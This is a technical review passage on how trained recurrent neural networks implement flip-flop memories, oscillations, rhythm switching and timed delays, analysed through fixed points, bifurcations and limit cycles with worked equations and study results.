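Other trained networks match the 27-point grid only in part. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) trained networks in which only a few units are ReLUs and the rest are linear. Each linear region of such a network can hold only one isolated fixed point, so the full grid would need at least five ReLUs, which give 32 regions. They trained some networks with six ReLUs from the start, and larger ones with ten, four of which they gradually made linear while retraining. They counted a fixed point of a successful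 network as matching the grid if it had the right stability and lay within 0.3 of its expected position.

Every network had all eight memories, but the directly trained networks had only about 24% of the grid's saddles, the ten-ReLU networks 28% and the reduced networks 41%. Yet the ten-ReLU networks generally made fewer errors than the reduced ones. The task fixes the positions of the memories, since the outputs have to be ±1 there, but barely constrains the positions of the saddles. A saddle can move far as long as ordinary pulses still cross the border between memories.

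### How one stable state becomes two

A network that starts with weak recurrent weights has to gain a second stable state during training. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) trained a network on a 1-bit flip-flop and derived equations for its learning. The network was simple enough for the equations to show how the second state appears.

Its recurrent matrix is uvᵀ/N, where u and v are lists of N numbers. This is a low-rank network with a single pair of vectors, so the recurrent input always points along u. Input pulses arrive along a third vector, m, and a fourth, z, holds the readout weights. The hidden state is therefore a mixture of m and u, and once a pulse has ended, the part along m decays. Only the coordinate along u, written κ, can hold a memory. If N is large and the entries of the vectors are jointly Gaussian, Ger and Barak's equations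 reduce at that point to

dκ/dt = −κ + sκ / √(1 + (π/2)aκ²)

where s = vᵀu/N measures how strongly activity along u excites itself, and a is the average squared entry of u. The square root comes from saturation, which weakens the feedback as activity grows.

The zero state is always a fixed point. Any other must make the square root equal to s, which gives

κ² = 2(s² − 1)/(πa)

This has a solution only if s is greater than 1. Near zero, activity changes at the rate s − 1, so it decays when s is below 1 and grows when s is above 1. As s passes 1, the stable state at zero becomes unstable and two new stable states separate from it. When a is 1, they are at ±0.37 for s = 1.1 and at ±0.89 for s = 1.5. The state at zero remains as the border between them, as in the one-unit latch when its weight passes 1.

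Ger and Barak drew all the entries independently from a standard normal distribution, with N at 1,000, so s starts within a few hundredths of 0 and training has to raise it past 1. The error can change gradually as s passes 1, because activity at s = 0.95 already takes about 20 time constants to fall to 37% of its value, which may be long enough to last until the next pulse. Each increase in s makes the memory decay more slowly, so gradient descent can move gradually towards two stable states. Early in training, however, the error barely changes with s. Raising s affects the output only if the pulse excites activity along u and the readout responds to it, and the overlaps that control those two effects also start near zero.

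The speed of learning depends partly on quantities that do not affect the network's output. Gradient descent changes u by an amount proportional to v and changes v by an amount proportional to u. Longer vectors make s grow faster, but the length of v does not appear in the equation for κ. Ger and Barak needed ten quantities to describe learning in this network, only seven of which affect its output. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore reach the split at different times. Ger and Barak showed a similar difference in two linear networks trained to act as filters. The networks responded identically before training, but only one network's error stalled on a plateau during training.

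On the flip-flop, the ten equations closely predicted the training error of the full 1,000-unit network when the learning rate was 0.05. They failed at a rate of 0.5 and with Adam, the optimiser that Jarne used, because the entries of the vectors stopped being Gaussian. The positions of the new states would then change, but the condition for the zero state to become unstable still holds, because saturation has no effect at zero and the growth rate there is s − 1 whatever the distribution.

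More bits require more pairs of vectors. Sussillo and Barak used FORCE learning, which changed only their network's three readout vectors. The outputs feed back into the network, so training amounted to adding a matrix built from three pairs of vectors. In the three latches, raising each weight past 1 in turn increases the number of attractors from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the total number of fixed points from 1 to 3, 9 and 27. A FORCE network usually starts from chaotic activity instead of a single stable state, so its memories cannot arise in exactly this way.

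*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a similar process in a classic Hopfield network with 81 units, which stores patterns as attractors. As the network learned, a series of bifurcations produced new potential memories. The study also tracks "useful" saddles, those with a single positive eigenvalue, separately from other saddles.

### Noise, overlapping pulses and unfamiliar pulse sizes

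Fixed points found without input or noise describe a memory that lasts forever, but with noise the memory lasts only until a chance disturbance pushes the state over a border. The eigenvalues at the memory do not give the distance to that border, so Ceni and colleagues measure it separately. In the three latches, the distance is 0.859 for changing one bit and √2 times that, about 1.21, for changing two at once. In a well-trained 500-unit network, they found that unwanted two-bit changes also required much larger displacements than one-bit changes.

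Another of their networks had a mean squared error of only about 0.001 but occasionally made visible mistakes. Its list of fixed points showed a cause that the average error had hidden, which was two extra attractors. One of them gave an output of about (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1), and the state could easily slip into it from the correct memory.

Pulse size matters because the threshold for flipping one bit may depend on the others. Ceni and colleagues also designed a two-unit network for two bits, in which each unit excites itself with a weight of 3 and the other unit with a weight of 3b. When b is 0.4, the network still has four attractors, but the two in which the bits agree have much larger basins. To flip a bit, a one-step pulse must add about 5 to that unit's summed input when the bits agree, but only about 0.95 when they disagree. The normal pulse adds 6 and always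 works, while a pulse half that size would work only when the bits disagree. At b ≈ 0.47, the two attractors in which the bits disagree meet their saddles and disappear.

Overlapping pulses can also flip bits that neither pulse would flip alone. In the same network with b at 0.4 and both bits positive, a pulse that subtracts 4.3 from one unit's input does not flip that unit's bit, because the other unit pulls it back. If both units receive such a pulse in the same step, both bits flip. The task that Ceni and colleagues used never has pulses on two channels at once, so a network trained on it is not trained on this case. Of the 56 possible changes from one 3-bit memory to another, 32 involve more than one bit, and the one-direction saddles on the edges do not describe them.

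Pulses can also be too large. In three separate latches, a larger pulse on the correct channel does no harm. But if a tenth of each pulse leaks into a neighbouring unit, a one-step pulse 6.5 times the normal size will flip the neighbour too. Trained networks spread each input over many units, so some leakage is likely, and testing pulses only up to the normal height cannot reveal these unwanted flips.

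### The same outputs without the eight fixed points

A network can also hold a bit without a fixed point, as some of Jarne's set-reset networks did by oscillating in their low state. Huang and colleagues produced another example from 64-unit networks trained on the 3-bit task, which initially had the usual eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. They looked for directions in which the weights could change with almost no effect on the outputs, took a small step that way, corrected any error in the outputs, and repeated the process.

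In one series of random steps, the eight fixed points disappeared. The hidden state kept drifting between pulses within a separate region for each memory. The outputs stayed constant because most of the drift was along directions that don't affect the readout.

Huang and colleagues also steered the changes to make the networks as different as possible from the original. All the networks they compared were still more than 99.9% accurate on ordinary trials, but they differed under harder conditions. One network, steered towards a different arrangement of hidden states, recovered less well when its hidden state was disturbed. Another, steered towards different dynamics, gradually lost its memory when the wait between pulses was much longer than in training.

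## Producing an oscillation

A flip-flop network can rest at a fixed point between pulses, but the activity of a network that produces a rhythm has to keep moving around a loop while its input stays constant. Sussillo and Barak still found that fixed points explain much of how such a network works.

Their sine-wave network had 200 units. Its constant input took one of 51 levels, each with its own target frequency, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. The slowest wave therefore took about 63 units of time per cycle, and the fastest about 10.5. During training, they first drove the network with the target wave to bring it into a suitable starting state. After training, the network produced the wave from the constant input alone.

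Sussillo and Barak then held the input constant at each of its 51 levels and searched for fixed points. At every level they found one in the middle of the loop that the activity traced, and it existed only at that input level. Each fixed point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones. The eigenvalues of the unstable directions formed a complex pair, whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency at every level.

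### Why the central point predicts frequency but not amplitude

As in the two-unit rotator, activity near the central point spirals outwards until saturation stops the growth. In continuous time, the real part of the eigenvalues determines how fast the activity grows, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. If saturation hardly changes the speed of rotation, activity rotates around the final loop about as fast as it did near the centre.

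The theory of the Hopf bifurcation makes this argument precise. A Hopf bifurcation occurs when a change in an input or a weight moves a complex pair of eigenvalues from a negative real part to a positive one. Activity near the fixed point used to spiral inwards and now spirals outwards. In the simplest case, a small stable limit cycle appears around the point. Near the transition, suitable coordinates reduce the motion to the normal form

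dr/dt = αr − cr³

dθ/dt = ω − dr²

where r is the distance from the fixed point, θ is the angle around it, and α ± iω are the eigenvalues. The constants c and d describe how the network departs from its linearization. If α and c are positive, growth stops at

r = √(α/c)

and the frequency there is

ω − dα/c

The Jacobian gives α and ω but not c, so it is not enough to predict the amplitude. ω approximates the frequency with an error proportional to α, so it is most accurate just after the oscillation appears. The amplitude grows as the square root of α, so it rises steeply at first. In the two-unit rotator, a growth factor of 1.01 gives an amplitude of about 0.2, and a factor of 1.04, which is four times as far past the threshold of 1, gives nearly 0.4.

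A continuous-time rotator shows how quickly the frequency prediction deteriorates. Let two units follow

dh/dt = −h + tanh(W h), with W = [[p, −q], [q, p]]

The Jacobian at zero has eigenvalues (p − 1) ± iq, so the linearization predicts a frequency of q. The normal form gives q/p, which agrees with Jarne's continuous-time formula. With p = 1.05 and q = 0.3, the loop has a radius of about 0.4 and activity moves around it at 0.286 radians per unit of time, 5% slower than the linearization predicts. With p = 1.5, the normal form gives a frequency a third lower than the linearization does. With p = 1.97 and q = 0.35, the network does not oscillate because activity settles at a fixed point. Its fixed points are the same as those of the discrete rotator that turned by 10 degrees and doubled its distance from zero at each step.

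The close match in the sine-wave network therefore depends on the central points being only weakly unstable, and Sussillo and Barak describe them as "slightly unstable". Their other check, that the linear term was at least twice the quadratic one along every loop, is weaker evidence than it seems. In the rotator, the quadratic term at the centre is zero however large the loop is, and the cubic term limits the growth. The cubic term may also do much to limit growth in the trained network, but their check doesn't include it.

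The constant input sets the frequency by moving each unit to a different part of its tanh curve, which changes the slopes that multiply the weights in the Jacobian. To cover a sixfold range of frequencies, the trained network has to change some units' slopes more than others', so that the imaginary part changes greatly while the real part stays just above zero. Reducing all the slopes equally would end the oscillation before the frequency changed much. In the rotator with p at 1.05, a 5% reduction is enough to end it, and lowers the predicted frequency by only 5%.

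### How a slow oscillation ends

For the four slowest frequencies, Sussillo and Barak found a second fixed point outside the loop. They set it aside because the central point behaved like those at the other frequencies. Their search probably missed a third point. The theorem that showed the flip-flop list to be incomplete also applies here, and it requires an odd number of fixed points unless one of them has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Fixed points also normally appear in pairs as an input changes. If a pair appears on the loop itself, the oscillation stops.

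Zemlianova, Bose and Rinzel (2024), in *Dynamical mechanisms of how an RNN keeps a beat*, found an oscillation that ends in this way. They trained a network of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units to follow a beat and then continue it. For one second the network received pulses at 2 to 8 hertz, and for the next second it had to keep the beat without them. A constant input, the context cue, specified the tempo throughout, from 0.2 for 2 hertz to 0.8 for 8 hertz, so the network did not have to remember it.

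Zemlianova and colleagues sorted the units into four groups by type and by when in the beat they were most active. Silencing one group of 56 excitatory units changed the range of tempos but did not stop the oscillation. They represented each of the other three groups with a single variable, using the trained network's average weights and a few values tuned by hand.

In this three-variable model, the oscillation becomes faster and smaller as the cue rises towards 1.57, where it vanishes in a Hopf bifurcation. As the cue falls towards 0.19, the oscillation stays large but slows down, and its period grows without limit. At 0.19, an attractor and a saddle appear together on the loop, and activity comes to rest. Just above 0.19, the trajectory spends most of each cycle passing a ghost in the same place.

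The full network behaved similarly. An attractor and a saddle merged at a cue of about 0.18, and activity spiralled into a stable fixed point above about 0.95. The slowest trained tempo has a cue of 0.2, very close to the merger. The ghost left by the merged points largely sets the period there, so the eigenvalues at a central fixed point should no longer predict it. Zemlianova and colleagues did not compare the period with that prediction.

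They also measured beats for cues from 0.1 to 1.1, although the noise-free network has a limit cycle only for cues between 0.18 and 0.95. Those simulations included noise, which probably accounts for the difference. For cues below 0.18, noise can push a resting network past the saddle and around the loop, and for cues above 0.95 it can keep exciting an oscillation that would otherwise die away.

*Modeling the rhythmic complexity of professional drumming with an oscillation-driven reservoir computer* points out that one constant input can select only a regular beat. Its model instead drives a reservoir with oscillators at fixed frequencies and trains a readout to combine the reservoir's activity into complex patterns.

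### Finding and testing limit cycles

Long simulations expose phantom oscillations, and they can also confirm a stable limit cycle if runs from several starting states all converge to the same loop.

A return map gives a quantitative test of a limit cycle's stability. The researcher chooses a surface that the trajectory crosses once per turn and records where each crossing occurs. The map takes each crossing to the next, so a limit cycle of the network corresponds to a fixed point of the map. The eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian at that point, called Floquet multipliers, give the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink in one turn. The cycle is stable if all of them have a modulus below 1.

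In the normal form, a small deviation in radius decays at the rate 2α, so over one period T it shrinks by a factor of e^(−2αT). For the continuous rotator with p = 1.05, this factor is about 0.11, and a disturbance almost disappears within two turns. With p = 1.005, the factor is 0.81, and about an eighth of the disturbance remains after ten turns. Close to a Hopf bifurcation, a simulation of only a few cycles may therefore fail to distinguish a stable cycle from a transient.

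Simulation does not find unstable cycles, which can form the border between two basins of attraction. For ReLU networks, Brändle and colleagues solve for cycles directly. The motion within each linear region has an exact formula, so they guess the sequence of regions the cycle visits and treat its starting point and the time spent in each region as unknowns. A cycle through four regions in a network with 25 variables has 28 unknowns, 24 for the coordinates of a starting point on a boundary and four for the durations. There are also 28 equations, because each stretch must end at a boundary and the last must end where the first began.

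The solution gives the exact position of the cycle, whether or not the cycle is stable. In a network fitted to voltage recordings from a cortical neuron, Brändle and colleagues found a stable fixed point and a limit cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spikes. The method needs a reasonable first guess, which is easy to get from a simulation if the cycle is stable but not if it is unstable.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Marraffa, Krause and colleagues built a two-variable model of a 100-unit network that generates sine waves. They started from the unstable plane at the central fixed point and extended it into a curved surface. Activity that starts on this surface stays on it. They then fitted polynomial equations to simulated motion on the surface. These equations have a limit cycle that attracts all other trajectories. When the input set the target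 frequency to 1.9 hertz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 hertz and the full network at 1.91.

The surface is also why the loop has a fixed point inside it. Every closed trajectory in a plane must enclose at least one fixed point, but this rule doesn't hold in 100 dimensions. Unlike the linearization, the reduced model includes the terms that limit growth, so it can describe the size of the loop as well as its frequency. The reduced model was less accurate for individual trajectories, with an average error of about 0.5 on a normalised scale. If the scale is the size of the oscillation, a constant lag of 29 degrees would produce an error of that size.

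### What stops an oscillation that a pulse started?

In the pulse-triggered task of Jarne and Laje, the 30-hertz output had to begin 20 milliseconds after the pulse. Eighteen of the 20 networks with orthogonal initial weights learned the task, as did 13 of the 20 with random normal initial weights. Every network trained on this task developed a limit cycle, whereas the logic gates had several kinds of solution.

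Jarne and Laje call the task a "finite-duration oscillator", but a stable limit cycle does not end by itself, and they describe no second pulse or other signal that would stop it. The simplest explanation is that the trial ends while the network is still oscillating. A 200-millisecond trial leaves time for fewer than five cycles after a 20-millisecond pulse and a 20-millisecond delay.

An input can stop an oscillation if it removes the cycle. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, activity in some trained networks followed a stable limit cycle while a cue was off. When the cue came on, a strong fixed point pulled activity away from the cycle. For an oscillation to stop without such an input, it would have to be a transient, or slowly changing activity in the network would have to eventually push it off the cycle.

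Running the network for several seconds after the pulse would distinguish these possibilities. On a stable limit cycle, the amplitude would stay constant. A transient whose amplitude is multiplied by 0.999 each millisecond would lose only about 15% of it in 160 milliseconds, but would fall to 37% of its initial amplitude after one second and below 1% after five. With an internal timer, the oscillation would continue at nearly full size and then stop at a consistent time after the pulse. Varying the pulse height would also help, because a stable cycle reaches the same amplitude after any pulse strong enough to start it, while the size of a small decaying oscillation depends on the pulse.

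The opposite mistake is also possible, since activity that eventually reaches a limit cycle may be far from it during the trial. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks that took longer than the task's delay to converge to their limit cycle. Further training slowed convergence even more. Networks can also develop limit cycles for tasks with no rhythm, such as the delay task in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025).

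Running the network for a long time without any pulse would test whether its silent state is stable. After an ordinary Hopf bifurcation the silent state is unstable, so noise should eventually start the oscillation. As in the AND networks, the activity could grow too slowly to be noticed within a trial. A disturbance that grows 1% per millisecond increases only about sevenfold in 200 milliseconds, but it has time to reach saturation in a run of a second or more.

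A network that reliably waits for its pulse needs a stable silent state as well as a stable cycle. A different form of the radial equation provides both:

dr/dt = −0.1r + r³ − r⁵

Here the cubic term increases growth and the fifth-order term limits it. The silent state is stable, and so is a cycle at r = 0.94. An unstable cycle at r = 0.34 separates them, so a pulse starts a lasting oscillation if it pushes the state past 0.34, and otherwise its effect dies away. The network is then a latch whose two stable states are silence and oscillation. Jarne and Laje report that their network did not oscillate without a pulse, which is consistent with this arrangement but also with slow growth from an unstable silent state.

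### Switching between rhythms

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks to change rhythm on command. A 100-millisecond pulse on one of four input channels selected a frequency band: theta (4–7 hertz), alpha (8–13), beta (14–29) or gamma (30–50). Pulses came 4.5 seconds apart, and between them the network had to keep most of its output power in the selected band without further input. The output was the unweighted average of all 100 units, and training adjusted each unit's time constant along with the weights.

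Because the input is off between pulses, the same dynamical system must be able to produce all four rhythms, whereas the sine-wave network needs only one rhythm at each input level. These networks need something like a flip-flop that stores oscillations as its memories. For their analysis, the researchers extended each interval to 8 seconds, well beyond the training length.

They looked for fixed points in one network whose beta and gamma rhythms used largely the same units. Of the 20 most strongly synchronised units in each rhythm, 16 were the same. The average activity across the whole network differed between the two rhythms, however, and searches near the two averages led to two different unstable fixed points. The eigenvalues at those points predicted the frequencies fairly well:

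| Rhythm | Growth per 1 ms step at the fixed point | Predicted frequency | Frequency in a free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1.008 | 27.7 Hz | 26.6 Hz |
| Gamma | 1.011 | 34.4 Hz | 32.0 Hz |

Both oscillations are slower than predicted, by 4% and 7%, and the error is larger for the one that grows faster. The continuous rotator is also slower than predicted, and its error is also larger where growth is faster, but two rhythms in one network are too few to establish a rule. The free runs lasted 5 seconds, long enough to distinguish frequencies about 0.2 hertz apart, so limited frequency resolution does not explain the difference.

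Yamaguti and Nakamura found two other ways that networks switched between the same pair of rhythms. In some networks, a different set of units produced each rhythm. In others, the units kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancelled in the average and others added up. The same kind of cancellation let units in the logic gates oscillate while the output stayed silent.

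To find out which units each rhythm depended on, the researchers held some units at their average activity, which removed a unit's oscillation but kept its effect on the overall level. Holding the fastest 10% of units reduced beta and gamma power to essentially zero in the median network. Holding the slowest 10% left 79% of beta power and 96% of gamma power. Theta depended on units of every speed, and holding any 10% of them abolished or greatly weakened it. Because the units were held from the start of each interval, the fast ones may be necessary for starting the fast rhythms, sustaining them, or both.

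### Storing a memory in the phase

A rhythm can also carry information in its timing. On an ordinary limit cycle, nothing corrects a disturbance that moves activity forward along the loop, so noise gradually shifts the phase. The network can avoid this drift by locking on to an external rhythm.

In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) trained networks to time their oscillations relative to a reference rhythm of about 8 hertz, recorded from the hippocampus of rats. Each network received the reference and then one of two brief stimuli. After one stimulus, it had to oscillate nearly in phase with the reference, and after the other, half a cycle later than that. The main network had 512 units and a low-rank weight matrix built from two pairs of vectors, so two internal variables and the phase of the reference were enough to describe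 its state.

A trial lasted only 0.8 seconds, or about six cycles, so Pals and colleagues used a return map to check whether the oscillations were stable. They replaced the recorded reference rhythm with a pure sine wave and sampled the two internal variables once per cycle. From 16 starting states, the samples converged within 13 cycles to two points, one for each memory. The researchers used Floquet multipliers to confirm that both limit cycles were stable. The cycles overlap in a plot of the two internal variables and separate only when the phase of the reference is included.

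A simple equation can reproduce this behaviour. Let ψ be the difference between the network's phase and that of the reference, and let

dψ/dt = −k sin 2ψ − s sin ψ

where k is the strength of the coupling and s the strength of a stimulus. Without a stimulus, the phase difference settles at either 0 or 180 degrees. If s rises above 2k, 180 degrees becomes unstable and the network moves to 0. It stays there after the stimulus ends, although both states are then stable again. In the trained network, a sufficiently strong stimulus likewise left only one stable cycle, but the other one disappeared by merging with an unstable cycle.

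Pals and colleagues found that the two cycles the memory depends on coexisted only for certain combinations of the reference's frequency and amplitude, and that a weaker reference worked only if it was also slower. Depending on the initial weights and the details of training, some networks stored the stimulus in the average activity of their units instead of using phase coding.

Storing which stimulus appeared is also easier than storing the order of several stimuli. *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* examined networks trained to remember a sequence of four stimuli. The phase at which the networks' units fired varied with an item's position, but the phases did not follow the order of the items in the networks or in people.

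## Waiting for a set interval

The delayed-response task requires a network to measure time, because no further input marks the end of the wait. A latch can store that the cue came, but not how long ago. Once activity settles at a stable fixed point, the hidden state is the same after 50 milliseconds as after 500, so no readout can be low at one time and high at the other. The hidden state does carry some timing information while it approaches the fixed point, but not for long. If the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 milliseconds, less than 1/20,000 of the original distance is left after 100 milliseconds, and noise hides it.

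To measure time, the hidden state must keep changing and not return to an earlier state before the response is due. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* gives an example in which three neurons reach the same combination of activities at several times, which makes the elapsed time ambiguous. *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* distinguishes two kinds of activity that can encode time: ramping, in which firing rates rise or fall steadily, and population clocks, in which neurons fire in sequence or follow more complex patterns.

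A recurrent network can time a set interval by drifting slowly past a near-fixed point, by moving partway around a limit cycle, or by following a long transient that is the same on every trial.

### Drifting past a near-fixed point

The simplest model of slow drift has one variable:

dx/dt = x² + r

If r is slightly positive, there is no fixed point, only a ghost at x = 0, where the speed falls to r. Rearranging the equation gives dt = dx/(x² + r), so the time taken to go from a to b is

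(1/√r) × [arctan(b/√r) − arctan(a/√r)]

For a path from far left to far right, the bracket approaches π, and the passage time is

T = π/√r

With r = 0.01, the passage takes 31.4 time constants, or 314 milliseconds if the time constant τ is 10 milliseconds. The state spends 29.4 of those time constants between −1 and 1, so the exact start and output threshold matter little if both are outside this range. Doubling the wait requires cutting the speed r to a quarter, 0.0025.

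Long waits therefore need very precise weights. At r = 0.01, lowering r by 0.001 lengthens the wait by only 5%. A wait of 100 time constants needs an r of about 0.00099, and the same decrease would make r negative. The ghost would then become a real attractor, and the network would never respond.

### Part of a turn around a limit cycle

A limit cycle can time a response if the output is low during one half of the turn and high during the other. If the state completes f turns per time constant and starts at the beginning of the low half, the response comes after half a period:

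T = 1/(2f)

A wait of 100 time constants needs f = 0.005, and an error of 0.0001 in f changes the wait by about 2%. Doubling the wait requires halving the speed.

The output goes low again after the second half of the turn, and the response repeats 200 time constants after it first began. If the trial ends during the first response, neither the drop nor the repeat affects the training error.

### Transients without a slow point or a cycle

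The simplest reproducible transient is activity passing along a chain of units. Suppose a network updates in steps, each unit excites only the next one with a weight of 1.5, and a cue sets the first unit to 0.859. The activity moves along one unit per step without fading, because 0.859 is the fixed point of the latch with the same weight. A readout from the twenty-first unit therefore responds 20 steps after the first becomes active. Jarne and Laje's networks had 50 units and steps of 1 millisecond, enough for such a chain to span 20 milliseconds, so their 20-millisecond delay task does not require a slow point or a limit cycle.

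The chain has a single fixed point, at zero, where every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is zero. Its timing comes entirely from the non-normal arrangement of the weights, so a fixed-point search would reveal almost nothing about this timer.

The chain also amplifies noise. A disturbance of 0.01 in the first unit grows to 0.85 after 15 steps, almost the size of a real signal. Laje and Buonomano (2013) addressed a similar problem in *Robust timing and motor patterns by taming chaos in recurrent neural networks* by training the recurrent weights of a chaotic network to reproduce a trajectory it had already produced after an input pulse. The trained network returned to that trajectory after a disturbance, so it could measure intervals of seconds despite considerable noise.

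### Two timers with the same activity during the trial

For *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues trained about 80,000 networks and compared slow drift with limit cycles. They began with 100-unit networks whose recurrent weight matrix had rank 2, so a plot of two internal variables can show the whole flow.

In the first task, each network started in a given state and, without a cue, had to output 0 for the delay and then 1 for the response period. With a delay of 75 milliseconds and a response period of 10 milliseconds, the result depended on the learning rate, the factor that multiplies the gradient in each weight update. At a rate of 1, training failed, although the gradient had fallen almost to zero. At 0.01, the network developed a limit cycle, and at 0.0001 it developed slow points.

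During the trial, the units of both successful networks fired in a sequence, and the two sequences looked alike. When the researchers let the networks run on after the trial, the limit-cycle network repeated its sequence, while the slow-point network settled at a fixed point. Recordings that stop at the response may therefore not be enough to identify which mechanism a network uses.

A network can also change mechanism during training. Kurtkaya and colleagues plotted the flow of one network at three stages of training on a task with a 150-millisecond delay and a 50-millisecond response. After 40,000 epochs, a line of slow points delayed the output, and the state came to rest at a fixed point after the trial. By 67,000 epochs the line had begun to curve into a circle, and by 130,000 the network had a limit cycle. Examining only the final network would not reveal that it had first solved the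 task with slow points.

A network can also combine the two mechanisms. Its limit cycle may pass through a ghost, as in the beat-keeping network at its slowest tempos. The state then slows down near the ghost on each cycle, so the network waits and still repeats its response.

### Requiring silence after the response

Most rank-2 networks developed limit cycles once the task also required the output to return to 0 for 30 milliseconds after the response. Tests on 1,600 networks, 100 for each combination of delay and task version, confirmed this. Longer delays also favoured limit cycles, even when the output did not have to return to 0.

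The likely reason is that the simple kind of slow-point network ends at a fixed point with a high output, so it would need another transition to become silent. On a limit cycle, the state leaves the high-output region anyway. According to an earlier preprint of the study, moving the output threshold is enough to fit the silent period into the cycle. With a delay of 180 milliseconds and 50 milliseconds each for response and silence, one turn of the cycle would take 280 milliseconds, and the output would be high for 18% of it. The silence lasts only until the next turn.

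### Eighty thousand networks

Most of the networks had no restriction on rank and learned delayed cue discrimination. One of two input channels carried a cue for 30 milliseconds. After a delay of up to 400 milliseconds, the network had to respond for 50 milliseconds on the matching output channel. The correct output was 0 for most of a long trial, so a network could reach a low average error by never responding. To prevent this, the researchers weighted errors more heavily during the response period.

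Slow points were the most common solution at short delays, and limit cycles were the most common at longer ones. When the delay was too long, networks could not learn the task. With a lower learning rate, they could learn longer delays and used slow points more often. When networks had to stay silent for 50 milliseconds after responding, only oscillating solutions appeared. The result also depended on the initial weights. At a delay of 180 milliseconds and a learning rate of 0.1, one network failed to learn the task, while another with a different random seed developed a limit cycle.

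These labels come from an automatic test, not from a search for slow points or closed orbits. The researchers ran each successful network for nine more trial lengths, took the first two principal components, and measured how much of the power in their correlations was at low frequencies. They classified a network as a slow-point solution if at least half the power was at low frequencies, and as a limit cycle otherwise. The test separates activity that keeps oscillating from activity that settles. But a chain that carried a signal to the output and then went quiet would also count as a slow-point solution, and a slowly decaying oscillation could count as a limit cycle. The results are therefore stronger evidence about what happens after the trial than about how each network measures the delay.

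For each learning rate, Kurtkaya and colleagues estimated the longest delay that networks could learn. The highest workable learning rate fell as a power of the delay, T^(−β). They fitted another exponent to the boundary beyond which slow-point solutions disappear. The estimates changed between the preprint, based on more than 35,000 networks, and the published version:

| Boundary | Toy-model prediction for β | Preprint | Published version |
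|---|---|---|---|
| No solution, no silence required | 2 to 3 | 2.40 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |
| No solution, silence required | None derived | 1.57 | 2.65 ± 0.23 |
| No slow-point solutions, no silence required | 4 to 5 | Not reported | 4.05 ± 0.10 |

The published exponents imply that doubling the delay lowers the highest workable learning rate by a factor of about 6.6, and the highest rate that still gives slow points by a factor of about 17. The preprint concluded from its value of 1.57 that required silence makes training more efficient, but the revised exponents hardly differ from each other. The two versions also fitted different curves to estimate the longest learnable delay. The change from 1.57 to 2.65 is several times the published margin of error, so that margin probably understates the real uncertainty.

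In a control task, networks had to respond as soon as the cue came and keep responding for a set time. The exponent was only 0.38, so the difficulty comes mainly from waiting, not from the length of the trial.

### Why long delays need small learning rates

The predicted exponents come from training the one-variable models above. In the slow-drift model, the state starts at 0 and covers only the right half of the path, so the response begins after a time π/(2√r). If the delay and the response period both last T, the correct value of r is π²/(4T²). If r falls below π²/(16T²), the response would come after the trial ends. A small change in r then has no effect on the error, so the gradient is zero and training stops permanently.

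Just above the correct value, the error rises with a slope of 2T²/π². One update moves r by this slope times the learning rate. If the learning rate exceeds

3π⁴/(32T⁴)

a single update from there can carry r all the way into the flat region. The limit is therefore proportional to T⁻⁴, and to T⁻⁵ if the delay is much longer than the response.

The same argument for the limit cycle gives a limit of 1/(24T²), or one proportional to T⁻³ for long delays. Limit cycles should therefore remain learnable at delays and learning rates where slow points do not, which matches the experimental results.

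The exponents differ because the passage time depends on √r. If training adjusted √r directly, the slow-drift model would have the same exponents as the limit cycle. But r is the more natural parameter because it is the speed at the slowest point, and small weight changes normally alter that speed in proportion to their size.

For long delays, the two limits are equal when the delay is π², or about 9.9, time constants. In networks with τ = 10 milliseconds, that is 99 milliseconds, close to the delay of about 100 milliseconds beyond which slow-point solutions became unusually rare. The match may be a coincidence, because measuring r or f in other units would move the crossing point without changing the exponents.

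### Storing information in activity that keeps changing

Activity that changes during a delay can also hold information about the cue. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Ichikawa and Kaneko trained a 256-unit network to compare the frequencies of two noisy sine waves. The first wave lasted about 15 time units, and the second began after a delay of 25 to 35. The frequencies ranged from 1 to 5, and the network was more than 95% accurate when they differed by more than 1.

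During the delay, the activity oscillated, and the oscillation slowly grew towards a limit cycle. By the end, its amplitude encoded the first frequency, with higher frequencies giving smaller oscillations. Waves that differed only in phase, which was irrelevant to the task, ended at different points on a loop of the same size. When the second wave arrived, the amplitude determined which way the state moved along another direction, and this movement gave the answer.

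Every trajectory ends on the limit cycle, so the cycle itself stores nothing about the first wave. The memory lasts only while the amplitudes remain distinct. Convergence took about a dozen times as long as the first wave and the delay together, so the memory could easily last through the delay. But the amplitude grows during the delay, so an unusually long one should make the first frequency seem lower than it was. Ichikawa and Kaneko describe the loss of the memory but not this bias.

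Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, found a wider range of solutions in 1,524 networks that had to compare two successive patterns. They trained the networks with a version of FORCE learning that corrected errors only during the delays and at the end of each trial. To classify a network, they stopped a trial at the end of a delay and let the network run without input:

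| Solution | Networks | What happened when the delay continued |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | Activity stayed at the memory state |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | Activity drifted to a fixed point that did not encode the memory |
| Limit cycle | 182 | Activity approached an oscillation |
| Mixed | 105 | The outcome depended on the stimulus |

The indirect networks stored the pattern along slow directions leading to the fixed point. Their units became active in sequence, and units whose activity peaked at neighbouring times were more strongly connected, as in a chain. These networks kept the memory for up to twice the normal delay, after which it gradually faded. In the direct networks, even a delay five times the normal length did not affect the memory.

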